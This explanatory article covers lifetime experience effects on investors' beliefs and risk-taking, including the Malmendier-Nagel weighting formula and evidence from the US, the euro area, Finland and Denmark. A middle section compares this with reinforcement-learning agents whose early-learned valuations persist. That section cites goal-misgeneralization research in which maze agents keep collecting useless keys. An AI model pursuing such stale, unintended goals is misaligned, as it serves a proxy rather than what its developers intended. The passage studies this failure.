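# Lifetime experience effects on beliefs and risk-taking, and whether early training could fix valuations in learned agents

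## What is an experience effect, and why ask about one in a trained system?

An experience effect is the extra influence that economic outcomes have on a person's beliefs or choices because the person lived through them rather than learning about them second-hand. Economists look for such effects mainly in investing, borrowing and forecasting. They ask, for instance, whether people who have lived through a stock market crash own fewer shares, or whether people who have lived through high inflation expect more of it. A related question in artificial intelligence is whether a system that learns from reward can keep valuing something because of its early training, even after later training has removed the reason to value it.

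The standard example in economics is the generation Americans call the "Depression babies". The US stock market collapsed in October 1929 and did not regain its 1929 peak until the 1950s. People who were teenagers or young adults in the 1930s supposedly stayed frugal and wary of shares for life, and the raw numbers are consistent with this. *New Lessons from Behavioral Economics* (Malmendier and Hamilton, 2024) reports that only 13% of them later invested in the stock market, less than half the rate of any later generation.

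For most of the twentieth century this was folklore. Malmendier and Nagel (2009), in *Depression Babies*, were the first to test it systematically, using US household surveys from 1964 to 2004. The term "experience effects" comes from the version they published in 2011. One reason the test came so late is that, as Malmendier and Nagel point out, a study of the Depression alone can hardly separate the downturn from everything else that generation had in common. People born around 1915 differ from people born around 1950 in many ways besides having lived through the crash. The other reason is that standard economics rules the effect out.

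### The prediction that experience effects violate

Standard models assume that people's tastes for risk are stable and unaffected by economic events. They also assume that people judge probabilities using all the available historical data, without giving extra weight to the years they have lived through. Under these assumptions, two investors of the same age, income and wealth who both know the full record of US stock returns should hold the same portfolio, even if one lived through a crash and the other was somewhere it did not reach and read about it later. According to *Experience Effects in Finance* (Malmendier, 2021), these models likewise imply that "living through a depression" should have the same effect as reading about it, after controlling for income, wealth and the depression's other economic consequences.

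That proviso matters because crises change people's circumstances as well as their outlook. Someone who lost a job and their life savings in the 1930s had less to invest afterwards, and an ordinary model could predict that they would hold fewer shares for that reason alone. *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise* (Malmendier, 2021) gives a milder case from the Covid-19 pandemic. Many people kept working from home after the danger had eased, but firms and staff had already paid the cost of setting it up, so the habit needs no psychological explanation. The paper contrasts this with an investor who understands why a diversified holding of shares is a good idea, but once lost money in the market and now keeps everything in fixed-interest savings.

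An experience effect is the influence of past experience on beliefs or risk-taking that remains after an economist has accounted for changed circumstances and missing information. Malmendier concedes that controlling for every direct and indirect consequence of a shock is often hard, so the reliability of any estimate depends on its controls.

### Beliefs, preferences, risk-taking and valuations

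In this literature, a belief is a judgement of how likely an outcome is, such as shares falling by a third next year. A preference is how much a person wants or minds an outcome, including how much risk they will bear for a given average gain. Risk-taking is behaviour, such as owning shares, and it depends on both. Someone may own no shares because they put the chance of a crash at one in five, or because they could not stand the loss even though they put the chance at one in fifty. Malmendier and Nagel used four measures: a survey question about willingness to take financial risk, ownership of shares, ownership of bonds, and the fraction of liquid assets in shares. They think all four probably reflect a mixture of beliefs and preferences.

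In the study of learning, a valuation is the worth a learner attaches to an action or situation. It can guide a choice even when the learner makes no forecast. For example, a saver may pick a savings account simply because picking it has turned out well before.

This is one reason why investors' portfolios can differ from what their survey forecasts would suggest. A portfolio is the result of many decisions, some of them years old. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, surveyed a large panel of wealthy retail investors and matched their answers to their holdings and trades. The investors' portfolios reflected their beliefs, but only weakly on average, and the strength of the relationship varied with wealth, attention, trading frequency and confidence. A change of belief did not predict when an investor would trade, but it did affect the direction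 and size of the trades.

Some of that gap may be inattention. Barberis and Jin (2026), in *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior*, propose another source. They draw on psychology and neuroscience, where many researchers now think that people combine two ways of learning. Model-based learning builds a model of how the world works and uses it to compute what each action should bring. Model-free learning keeps a running score for each action from the rewards it has brought, without such a model. Only the model-based system contains a forecast, so investors use that system alone to answer a survey about future returns, while both systems affect what they buy.

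### Four features of the evidence

Malmendier draws four features from the research on people:

- Past outcomes influence beliefs and choices for years, sometimes for decades.
- Recent experiences count for more than earlier ones, a pattern called recency.
- The influence is specific to its domain: bad years for shares reduce ownership of shares, and not of bonds.
- Expertise gives little protection: US central bankers' inflation forecasts lean towards the inflation they have personally lived through.

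Popular accounts of Depression babies emphasize how long the influence lasts and tend to overlook that recent experiences matter more. Young people react more strongly to a recent crash, but simple averaging can explain this. If people judge the market by averaging over the years they have lived, one terrible year makes up a thirtieth of a 30-year-old's record and a sixtieth of a 60-year-old's. Malmendier and Hamilton explain the age difference this way, without needing to assume that being young itself makes an experience more influential.

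### How a trained agent learns

The running score in Barberis and Jin's account of investors is also basic to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. This shared calculation is the best reason to ask about experience effects in machines as well as people.

For each action, the agent stores an estimate of the reward that the action will bring, now and later. This is the action's value estimate. After acting, the agent computes a reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the value now expected to follow, minus the stored estimate. It then adds this error, multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate, to the estimate.

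new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × reward prediction error

Suppose an estimate starts at 0, the action always brings a reward of 1 and nothing after it, and the learning rate is 0.1. The error on the first try is 1, so the estimate rises to 0.1. On the second try the error is 0.9, and the estimate rises to 0.19. After twenty tries it is about 0.88. If the action then stops bringing a reward, the errors turn negative and the estimate shrinks by a tenth with each try, falling to about 0.11 after twenty more. A learner like this forgets fairly quickly, as long as it keeps trying the action.

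Large AI systems usually store what they have learned across the many adjustable numbers of a neural network, rather than in a list of separate estimates. Each training step changes many of these numbers at once, so training on one task can disturb behaviour on another. Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing, with no reward involved. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual parts of the next stage, post-training, as supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Developers intend some of this later training to shape the values a system will act on, so it is important to know what happens to the leanings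 it already had.

Research on experience effects contrasts living through an event with reading about it. That contrast does not transfer neatly to a language model, because its pretraining is all reading. But we can still ask whether something a model learns early still affects its behaviour after conditions have changed.

Brown and Young give some reason to think it might. They trained small agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained them to find a different object, and tested them in mazes that held pairs of objects. Features of the original object still attracted the agents somewhat after the second stage, even when the new object did not share them. But the second-stage mazes in that comparison contained only the new object, so the agents met no evidence against the old one. It would be more surprising if an old value survived such evidence.

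### The keys and the chests

A small game illustrates that harder case. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and locked chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, but picking up a key earns nothing. The agent still learns to collect keys because it needs them to open chests.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) defines the terms used here. Reward is what a situation gives immediately, and value includes the rewards expected to follow. A goal is instrumental if it is a means to something else and terminal if it is an end in itself. In the paper's example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy, and an observer cannot tell which from the choice alone. A key in the maze has no reward but a high value, so the agent values it instrumentally.

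Now someone unlocks all the chests, and training continues. Fetching a key takes extra time and gains nothing. If the agent keeps collecting keys even after rounds in which it could have learned that chests open without them, it has what this discussion will call a fixed valuation. This is an instrumental valuation that still drives behaviour after the thing valued has stopped being useful and data showing this has been available. The definition requires available data because an agent that has never met an unlocked chest is merely out of date.

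*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment that changed the ratio of keys to chests rather than the locks. The researchers trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Chests still needed keys in the new mazes, and the agent was not trained there, so it had no chance to learn to leave the extra keys.

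The problem would have been hard to see in the original mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a version of the same game in which an agent rewarded for keys as well as chests still opens the chests when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but goes after keys when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. Outside this game, too, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent built on an off-the-shelf language model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, even after they had removed the door it opened.

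### Three claims about early experience

The claim that early experience "sticks" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Evidence from investors supports the mildest claim, that early experience still has some influence later in life. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that the stock market's fall in 2008 has a weight of about 6.7% in the lifetime average of someone aged 30 in 2009. The weight falls to 3.8% when that person is 40, and to 1.7% at 60.

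The same estimates are evidence against primacy, the stronger claim that early experience has more influence than later experience. They imply that a 60-year-old gives the year just ended a weight of a little over 3%, about twice the weight given to a crash three decades earlier. The case for primacy in people rests on a separate literature about the "impressionable years", the hypothesis that experience in late adolescence and early adulthood has the greatest lasting influence.

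The strongest claim is that early experience cannot be overwritten. It concerns how a learner responds to new evidence, so a snapshot of the weights at one moment cannot establish it. Malmendier describes experience effects as long-lasting but "not immutable", since new experiences continue to have effects too. Her article with Hamilton, written for a wider audience, describes the trauma of the Depression as having altered a whole generation, which a reader could easily take to mean that the change was permanent.

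In the maze, each claim needs its own test. To test for some lasting influence, a researcher would train one agent on locked chests and then on unlocked ones, train another on unlocked chests only, and count the useless keys each picks up. To test for primacy, the researcher would train agents in both orders, with equal time on each stage, and check whether the first stage affects an agent's final behavior more than the second. To test for permanence, the researcher would keep training the agent on unlocked chests, make sure it opens some without a key, and see whether it ever stops collecting keys. An agent that took ten times as long to lose the habit as to acquire it would be a very slow learner, but its early training could still be overwritten.

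## How is a lifetime of experience measured and weighted?

To test for an experience effect, an economist has to represent a person's history in a regression. Giving each past year its own coefficient would be awkward because, as Rossmann (2019) points out in *Does Experience Shape Subjective Expectations?*, people of different ages would need different numbers of variables. Malmendier and Nagel instead condense each history into a single number, a weighted average of the annual stock returns since the person's birth, which they call the experienced return. Many later studies use the same formula.

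The returns are for the whole US stock market after inflation, not for the person's own savings, so someone who has never owned a share still counts as having experienced the 2008 crash. Malmendier and Nagel acknowledge that people's actual experiences depend on what they owned and how closely they followed the news, and they use the market's return as a stand-in. Random error in this stand-in would normally shrink an estimated effect rather than create one.

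### The weighting function

For a person of a given age, the weight on the return k years ago is:

weight = (age − k)^λ ÷ (the sum of (age − j)^λ over all past years j, from 1 to age − 1)

The term "age − k" is the person's age when the return occurred. The formula raises that age to the power λ, the weighting parameter, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. If λ is 0, every year counts equally. If λ is above 0, recent years count for more, and if it is below 0, early years count for more. At λ = 1, the weight is proportional to age, so a return at age 40 counts twice as much as one at age 20.

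These are the weights for a 50-year-old:

| Years ago | Age at the time | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 40 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 30 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 20 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 10 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Malmendier and Nagel's estimates of λ for US investors range from 1.1 to 1.9, depending on the measure of risk-taking, so the weights fall a little faster than those in the λ = 1 column.

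Averaging over a lifetime is enough to make young people react more strongly to the same event. Malmendier gives an example in which an asset pays dividends of 6, 6 and then 12. With λ = 1, someone who has lived through only the last payment expects 12 next time, someone who has lived through the last two expects 10, and someone who has lived through all three expects 9. They all know the full record, but they disagree because they average over different parts of it. The disagreement never disappears because new people with short histories keep entering the market.

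### Estimating the weights and the effect together

Malmendier and Nagel then ask whether the experienced return predicts what people do. For share ownership they use a probit model, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to other variables:

probability of owning shares = Φ(α + β × experienced return + controls)

The function Φ converts any number into a probability. β measures how strongly experience affects ownership. The controls include income, wealth, age and survey year.

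Calculating an experienced return requires a value of λ, so Malmendier and Nagel estimate λ and β together by maximum likelihood. In effect, they try a value of λ, calculate every household's experienced return, find the β that fits best, and record how probable households' actual choices are under the model. They keep the pair of values that makes those choices most probable. Multiplying β by the weight on a particular year gives the effect of that year's return.

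The evidence on λ can be no stronger than the evidence on β, because if experience had no effect (β = 0), every value of λ would fit equally well.

### The same weights as a learning rate

Malmendier and Nagel (2012), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, describe the same idea as a rule for updating. Like the reward learner described earlier, a person corrects an old estimate by a fraction of each surprise. But here the fraction shrinks with age: it is θ/age, where θ is a constant. If θ is 3 and surprises arrive once a year, a 30-year-old moves 10% of the way towards each new figure and a 60-year-old moves 5%. (The paper works in quarters, which changes the size of the steps but not the pattern.)

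This rule produces nearly the same weights as the formula above. We can see why by working out how much an event at age a counts at a later age T.

1. At age a, the event enters the estimate with a weight of θ/a.
2. At each later age j, the person moves a fraction θ/j towards the new figure and keeps a fraction 1 − θ/j of the old estimate. The weight of the event shrinks by that factor.
3. Multiplying these factors together for every age from a + 1 to T gives roughly (a/T)^θ. This is because the logarithm of each factor is about −θ/j, and the sum of 1/j over those ages is about ln(T/a).
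4. The weight at age T is therefore about (θ/a) × (a/T)^θ, which equals θ × a^(θ−1) ÷ T^θ.

At a fixed age T, the weight is proportional to a^(θ−1). In the weighting function it is proportional to a^λ, so the two match when θ = λ + 1. Malmendier and Nagel prove that a learning rate which falls with age in a slightly more complicated way reproduces the weighting function exactly, and that (λ + 1)/age approximates that rate very closely. In the simplest case, θ = 1, the learner moves 1/age of the way towards each new figure. This produces a running average, so every year counts equally and λ is 0.

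Adding up the weights from birth to age a gives the share of the total that early life carries:

share of the first a years = (a/T)^(λ+1)

For a 60-year-old, the first 20 years carry 33% of the weight at λ = 0 and 11% at λ = 1. At λ = 1.3, the US estimate for share ownership, they carry about 8%, while the most recent 20 years carry about 61%. At λ = 3, the first 20 years carry just over 1%.

### How a constant learning rate differs

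Macroeconomists often assume a constant learning rate instead. With a constant rate g, an observation has a weight of g × (1 − g)^k after k more periods. The weight decays exponentially, losing the same fraction every year however old the person is. The simple reward learner described earlier has a constant learning rate of 0.1, so an outcome keeps about 1.5% of its original weight after forty more tries.

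Under the θ/age rule, forgetting slows as people get older. If θ is 2, an event loses 44% of its weight as a person goes from 30 to 40, but only 23% as they go from 70 to 80. Old experiences therefore keep more weight than they would if forgetting continued at its initial rate.

The experience-based rule and the constant-rate rule are hard to tell apart in data on average forecasts. Malmendier and Nagel average their experience-based weights over all age groups and find that a constant rate of 0.018 per quarter matches them best. Two earlier studies that fitted constant rates to economy-wide data found similar values, 0.0183 and 0.02. Comparing age groups can distinguish the rules, because under a constant rate the young and the old would react equally to a surprise.

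### The 2008 crash

Malmendier and Nagel illustrate their estimates with the 2008 crash. US shares lost about 36% after inflation that year. The average annual return since 1871 was 8.2%, so 2008 fell short of it by about 44 percentage points. The crash lowered the experienced return by about 3 points for someone aged 30 in 2009 and by about 1.5 points for a 60-year-old. The model predicts that share ownership would fall by about 3 percentage points among 60-year-olds and by about 6 points among 30-year-olds, about 20% of whom owned shares in 2007.

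When λ is 1, the weight on the 2008 crash is a person's age in 2008 divided by the sum of all the ages they have lived through. The younger person was 29 in 2008, and the sum is 435 at age 30, 780 at age 40 and 1,770 at age 60. That gives weights of 6.7%, 3.7% and 1.6%, which are within 0.1 point of the 6.7%, 3.8% and 1.7% quoted earlier. The weight falls because each later year adds to the sum. If the effect on ownership shrinks in proportion, the crash would still be lowering this person's chance of owning shares by about 1.5 points at age 60.

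These predictions assume that everything else stays equal. If a whole generation bought fewer shares, prices would change, and so would the returns that everyone experienced next. The predictions also depend on which estimates are used. *Experience Effects* (Malmendier, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives larger effects for the same crash, with a weight of 8.9% at age 30 and falls of 10 and 5 points in ownership.

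### Separating experience from age, year and birth cohort

Young and old people differ in more than the returns they have lived through. People may take less risk as they age, everyone may buy shares in a boom year, and each generation may have its own habits. Dummy variables let a regression give each group its own level, but a regression with a dummy for every age, survey year and birth year (or cohort) cannot separate all three effects, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year.

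Suppose share ownership rises by one point with each year of age. The data would look the same if age had no effect, each calendar year added a point, and each later year of birth took a point away. *The age-time-cohort problem* (Schulhofer-Wohl, 2018) gives the general case, in which adding k points per year of age, subtracting k per calendar year and adding k per year of birth cancels out for every person in every survey. Researchers usually choose between these explanations by making an assumption, for example that generations show no steady trend. Schulhofer-Wohl shows that if the assumption is wrong, the estimates will generally be wrong too, and that trying a few alternatives does not reveal which one is right. Researchers can estimate from the data how the slope of the age effect changes over a lifetime, but not the overall slope.

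Malmendier and Nagel avoid this problem by using the experienced return, which they calculate from the historical record, instead of estimating a separate level for each cohort. The experienced return differs between people in the same survey and changes for each cohort over time, so they can keep the dummies for age and year. Because birth year is survey year minus age, those dummies also absorb any steady drift from one generation to the next. The remaining variation comes from how differences between age groups change over time.

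In the US, young households owned fewer shares than older ones in the early 1980s but more in the 1990s, so a fixed effect of being young cannot explain both periods. The young households of the early 1980s had known mainly the poor returns of the 1970s, whereas older people had also lived through the good years of the 1950s and 1960s. By the 1990s, there was a new group of young households who had known mostly a boom.

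The year dummies also help separate lived experience from second-hand knowledge. Everyone surveyed in 1980 could look up the same historical record and read the same professional forecasts. If that shared information moved everyone's views equally, the 1980 dummy absorbs the effect. The inflation paper explicitly models each person's forecast as a mixture, with a share β from their own experience and a share 1 − β common to everyone.

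Dummies cannot remove an influence that affects age groups differently and also changes over time. For instance, older people buy different things from younger people, so they may face a different inflation rate. Malmendier and Nagel checked for this in an early draft, using a US price index for the elderly that begins in the 1980s. Adding this control barely changed the effect of experience on forecasts five to ten years ahead (β went from 0.70 to 0.73), but it raised θ from about 1.5 to about 3.1. By the formula above, that cuts the share of weight on a 60-year-old's first 20 years from 19% to 3%. The evidence here is therefore stronger for the existence of an experience effect than for the exact weight on early life.

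### Wealth, cohort traits and the shape of the curve

The rival explanation, that people lose wealth in a crash, could in principle account for the whole pattern. Malmendier and Nagel control for wealth and income, but surveys measure both imperfectly. They offer two further arguments. First, earlier research had found that wealth affects whether people own shares, but not what fraction of their assets shareholders keep in shares or how much risk people say they will accept. Experience predicts all three. Second, good bond returns also make people richer. If wealth were the real cause, these returns should lead people to buy more shares, but they do not. The second argument is more persuasive because it does not depend on measuring wealth well.

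A lasting trait of a generation, such as its schooling or upbringing, could also produce the same result if it happened to correlate with the returns that generation lived through. Because experienced returns keep changing within each cohort as it ages, Malmendier and Nagel can also add dummies for almost every cohort, leaving out just enough to avoid the problem described in the previous section. These dummies control for any trait that stays fixed, but not for one that changes over a cohort's life in step with the market. Such a trait would have to follow the booms and crashes quite closely to produce the same result.

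The choice of formula is also open to question, because a single λ only lets the weights rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat. They cannot give extra weight both to last year and to the years around age 20, as some accounts of youth would require. Malmendier and Nagel tried curves with humps, U-shapes and steps, and none fitted better. Malmendier cautions that these surveys mostly sample different people each time, and that data following the same people for decades might distinguish between the shapes more sharply.

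The formula also starts counting at birth, before people can follow the stock market. This matters little, because at λ = 1.3 the first ten years carry only about 2.5% of a 50-year-old's total weight. Ampudia and Ehrmann (2014), in *Macroeconomic Experiences and Risk Taking of Euro Area Households*, moved the starting point ten years in either direction and found that the choice was not critical.

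### Does the method give the same answer elsewhere?

Ampudia and Ehrmann ran the most direct replication, applying Malmendier and Nagel's code to more than 58,000 households in eleven euro-area countries. Households that had experienced higher returns again took more risk, and the effects were similar in size to those in the United States. But the European households put more weight on recent years. Ampudia and Ehrmann estimate λ at 3.9 for willingness to take financial risk and 5.2 for share ownership, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 in the United States. For willingness to take risk, a 30-year-old European gives last year's return a weight of 15.6%, about twice the 7.9% for an American of the same age. At values of λ this high, the first 20 years of a 60-year-old's life carry less than 1% of the total weight.

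One reason not to read too much into the gap is that Ampudia and Ehrmann had only one round of the survey, so they compared people across countries rather than across years. Vellekoop, in comments on their paper, doubts that giving each country its own fixed level is enough to remove differences in institutions and investment culture. Vellekoop also questions whether every household experiences stock returns when so few own shares. In the survey, ownership ranged from 3% of households in Greece to 22% in Finland. Every household in the sample had also recently lived through the 2008 crash, and Ampudia and Ehrmann find that recent experience weighs more heavily in the countries where the crash was most severe. λ may therefore depend partly on recent events, rather than being a fixed feature of how people learn.

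Vellekoop also criticizes the formula for assuming that memories fade smoothly. People compare one crash with another, so a new crash may revive the memory of an old one. Ampudia and Ehrmann report some evidence that crashes have an effect beyond that of average returns. They counted the years in which each person had seen share prices fall by more than 20%, and found that each such year lowered the chance of owning shares by about 2 percentage points. But they gave a crash forty years ago the same weight as one last year. In doing so they assumed that the effect persists, so their result cannot show that it does.

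Rossmann applied the weighting function to US survey answers from 1978 to 2017. Recent years again weighed more in people's expectations about inflation and unemployment. For expectations about business conditions, where Rossmann measured experience by stock returns, the weights were almost equal across a person's life. Equal weights would give a 60-year-old's first 20 years a third of the total, the same as any other 20 years but far more than the other estimates imply.

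## How much does experience change what people invest in?

Most estimates of how strongly experience affects investing build on the 2011 version of Malmendier and Nagel's study. Malmendier and Nagel used about 51,000 observations from 19 rounds of the Survey of Consumer Finances and its predecessors, covering 1960 to 2007. They controlled for age, income, wealth, survey year, education, marriage, children and retirement.

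Malmendier and Nagel measure the effect of experience by comparing two households. One has lived through poor years for shares, with an experienced return at the 10th percentile, or about 6% a year after inflation. The other has lived through good years, with a return at the 90th percentile, or about 12%. They report that the second household is 10.2 percentage points more likely to own shares, which is a large difference given that 34.2% of households in the sample owned any. The same comparison for bonds gives a difference of 11.4 points, against average ownership of 37.6%. The estimate of λ for owning bonds is 1.3, the same as for shares, so recent years again count more than early ones.

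### The United States and the euro area

The figures below compare US results with those from Ampudia and Ehrmann's euro-area replication. Each figure is the difference between a household at the 90th percentile of experienced returns and one at the 10th. The US figure for the fraction of assets in shares comes from Gorman's *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a summary of Malmendier and Nagel's working paper.

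| Measure of risk-taking | United States | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take some financial risk | 10.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Owns shares | 10.2 points (average 34.2%) | 11 points (average 13%) |
| Fraction of liquid assets in shares | 5.7 points | 5 points |
| Owns bonds | 11.4 points (average 37.6%) | weak evidence of an effect |

The effect on share ownership is about the same in percentage points, but it is much larger relative to the average ownership rate because so few Europeans own shares. It is also about as large as the effect of working in the financial sector. Government bond yields in the euro area almost converged between 1999 and 2010, so the weak result for bonds may reflect a lack of variation.

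Ampudia and Ehrmann also ran a placebo test in which they assigned each age group in a country the stock market history of another country, chosen at random. These histories did not predict who owned shares, which makes it less likely that the main result is a statistical accident.

In another check, they looked only at households that already owned shares and found that experience did not significantly predict how much of their money was in shares. In Europe, experience seems to affect whether people enter the market rather than how much they invest once they are in it. This weakens one of Malmendier and Nagel's arguments against the wealth explanation, because that argument relied on experience predicting how much shareholders invest.

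In the published version of their paper, Ampudia and Ehrmann report that booms raise share ownership but the effect eventually fades, whereas crashes stay in households' memory and keep ownership lower. The standard formula cannot produce this difference because it gives good and bad years the same weight if they are equally far in the past.

Newer American data also support the original finding. Malmendier extended the comparison of older and younger households from 2007 to 2019 and found that the link between their experienced returns and their share ownership had become stronger. She also found that share prices are high relative to company earnings when the average investor has experienced high returns, as in the 1960s, 1990s and 2010s. This pattern is harder to interpret because rising prices are a large part of what makes experienced returns high. Malmendier replies that the correlation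 would not appear at other plausible values of λ.

### Workers in Finland's depression

All these estimates treat people of the same age in the same country as having had the same experience. *Formative Experiences and Portfolio Choice* (Knüpfer, Rantapuska and Sarvimäki, 2017) instead compares Finnish workers whose local job markets fared differently in the same crisis. Between 1990 and 1993, Finland's economy shrank by 10% and unemployment rose from 3% to 16%. One cause was the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had bought about a fifth of Finland's exports. Some industries, such as shipbuilding, had sold more than 80% of their exports there.

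The researchers used official records on 838,881 people born between 1950 and 1965 who were employed at the end of 1990. They divided these people into 817 groups by region and occupation, and calculated how much more time each group spent unemployed in 1991–93 than in the four years before. Then they looked at who owned shares in 2005. They controlled for region and for occupation, so general differences such as those between Helsinki and the countryside, or between welders and accountants, could not produce the result.

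A typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) was about 4 percentage points more time unemployed, or roughly six weeks over the three years. Workers in a group that fared worse by this amount were 2.8 to 3.6 points less likely to own shares more than a decade later, when average ownership was 22%. The groups were not perfectly comparable, since the worse-hit ones contained somewhat fewer graduates, but the 2.8-point estimate controls for education. In comparisons between siblings, the effect was still 2.2 points.

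Unemployment also makes people poorer, which could explain their reluctance to buy shares. The same difference in exposure was associated with 6.7% lower earnings over the following twelve years and 9% lower net worth in 2005. The effect fell to 1.2 points when the study controlled for later income, wealth and unemployment. Knüpfer and colleagues advise caution in interpreting this estimate, because these controls are themselves partly results of the depression.

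They therefore looked for people who saw the depression up close without suffering financially. One group was workers with very secure jobs, such as doctors, priests, judges and air traffic controllers. Only 8.4% of them were unemployed for even a month during the depression, compared with 25.7% of the full sample. The researchers tested whether these workers invested differently if their neighbours had fared badly, and did a similar analysis for people whose parents or siblings had. A typical worsening in the neighbours' or relatives' job markets lowered risky investment by 0.4 to 0.6 points, although it did not predict the investor's own income, employment or wealth. Knüpfer and colleagues conclude that at least 11% of the effect of first-hand experience has nothing to do with money or jobs. They call this a lower bound because other people's troubles probably matter less than one's own.

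These second-hand effects could also arise from imitation. A doctor whose neighbours have all sold their shares may hear less about the stock market and see fewer people investing in it. The doctor's behaviour would then depend on what the neighbours do now, without the depression having had any lasting effect on the doctor.

Comparing people who now live and work in similar places helps with this problem. The researchers matched workers from badly hit groups to similar workers from less affected groups, and found that share ownership was 4.2 points lower among the badly hit workers. When they also matched workers on their region and occupation in 2005, the gap shrank to 0.6 points. This smaller gap was still statistically significant, so some influence lasted after people moved to a new environment. But the drop suggests that much of the original gap is tied to people's present surroundings,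 unless those who moved were unusually resilient.

### Danes who lost money in their own bank

While the Finnish workers lost jobs, the people studied in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Andersen, Hanspal and Nielsen, 2019) lost money on shares. The paper compares them with people who saw others lose money on shares. Danes commonly bought shares in the bank where they kept their accounts. Eight listed Danish banks defaulted between 2008 and 2012, and more than 108,000 shareholders lost an average of 17.9% of their portfolios.

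Tracking these investors after the crash would be misleading. When share prices fall, someone who does nothing ends up with less of their wealth in shares, which looks the same in the data as a decision to avoid risk. The researchers instead studied people who inherited shares from a parent. An heir who does nothing keeps the shares, so an heir who ends up with fewer has chosen to sell. The inheritance also more than made up for the earlier loss, so it is hard to argue that these people sold because they had become poorer.

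Nielsen's university, HKUST (2019), summarizes the published results. Heirs who had lost money themselves cut the fraction of their liquid wealth in stocks by 9.2 percentage points, from about 30%. Heirs whose close relatives had lost money cut it by 1 point. Heirs who only lived near a failed bank behaved much like everyone else.

People who buy shares in their own bank may simply be a different kind of investor. To check, the researchers compared people who inherited before and after their bank failed, since the date of a parent's death is unrelated to the date of a bank's failure. Those who inherited before the failure increased their holdings of risky assets by 3.1 points, while those who inherited afterwards cut theirs by 9.2 points, a difference of 12.3 points. An earlier draft in Hanspal (2017), *Essays in Household Finance*, put the cut at 6.0 points and the difference at 6.8, so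 the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Of the evidence on investing, this study comes closest to the definition of an experience effect, because it compares people who suffered a loss with people who learned about one from a close relative. The gap between 9.2 points and 1 point is large, although some relatives may have known little about the loss. The study cannot rule out an effect from living through the general crash, since everyone it compared had done so. It covers heirs only from 2006 to 2012, which is too short a period to show whether the caution lasts for decades.

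The size of the effect may also be specific to banks, since failures of other companies had a smaller effect. Hanspal notes that many customers had bought the shares on their own bank's advice, and that according to the Danish regulator, advisers often breached their duty to clients. So part of the response is probably a loss of trust in people who gave bad advice, which is sensible. But that loss of trust would justify spreading money across many different shares, whereas these investors tended to sell and hold cash.

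### How far does the effect spread?

Malmendier and Nagel provide the main evidence that experience effects are domain-specific. When they included experienced stock returns and experienced bond returns in the same regression, neither predicted who owned the other asset. If a crash made people more timid in general, it should also put them off other risky investments. Malmendier also cites Huang's finding that investors who had earned good returns in one industry were more likely to invest in that industry again.

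The separation is less clean in the European data. Ampudia and Ehrmann found that experienced bond returns had a significant effect on share ownership, though including them reduced the effect of stock returns only somewhat.

Experiences outside financial markets seem to affect a wider range of investments. In Finland, workers from groups badly hit by unemployment were less likely to own bond funds, mixed funds and derivatives as well as shares. Knüpfer and colleagues had expected this, because unemployment is not tied to any one asset market. Once they controlled for later income and wealth, only the effect on derivatives remained statistically significant. *The shadow of the past* finds that, in a survey of older Americans from 2004 to 2010, people who had lost a child or suffered a physical attack had less money in risky assets. The difference was similar in size to the change at the start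 of the 2008 crisis, and the link with the loss of a child was long-lasting. These are correlations, and a parent who has lost a child may also have different reasons to save.

The Danish heirs' choices suggest that the boundaries between domains may not follow the usual asset classes. The heirs were more likely to sell bank shares than other shares, and more likely to sell funds run by banks than funds run by other firms. Malmendier calls it an open question which experiences people group together, so "domain" is still partly a label researchers apply after seeing the result.

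### Educated investors and company managers

Malmendier and Nagel also tested whether experience matters less to people who are likely to know more about finance. The effect of experience was about as strong for college graduates as for non-graduates, and for households with above-average liquid assets as for the rest. But neither a degree nor high liquid assets guarantee financial knowledge. By contrast, a separate paper by Valev, also called *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, used a Bulgarian survey taken 12 years after a banking crisis. It found that people who had lost money in the crisis were more likely to expect another, but only if they were less informed about the economy.

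Studies of professionals provide a stronger test. Malmendier describes Greenwood and Nagel's finding that young fund managers put more money into technology shares during the late-1990s boom than older managers did. She and her colleagues found that company managers who grew up in the Great Depression avoided outside finance, especially issuing new shares. Other researchers found that managers who were running companies during the Depression continued to avoid heavy debt afterward.

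A manager's early career may affect later decisions for other reasons, though. Schoar and Zuo (2011), in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, studied chief executives who began their careers in recessions. They became chief executives sooner, but at smaller firms. They borrowed less, cut more costs, and spent less on research and equipment. Schoar and Zuo trace most of this to the first job. People who start work in a recession tend to join smaller or private firms, and they may learn a cautious style there. The recession would then matter mainly because it affected where they trained.

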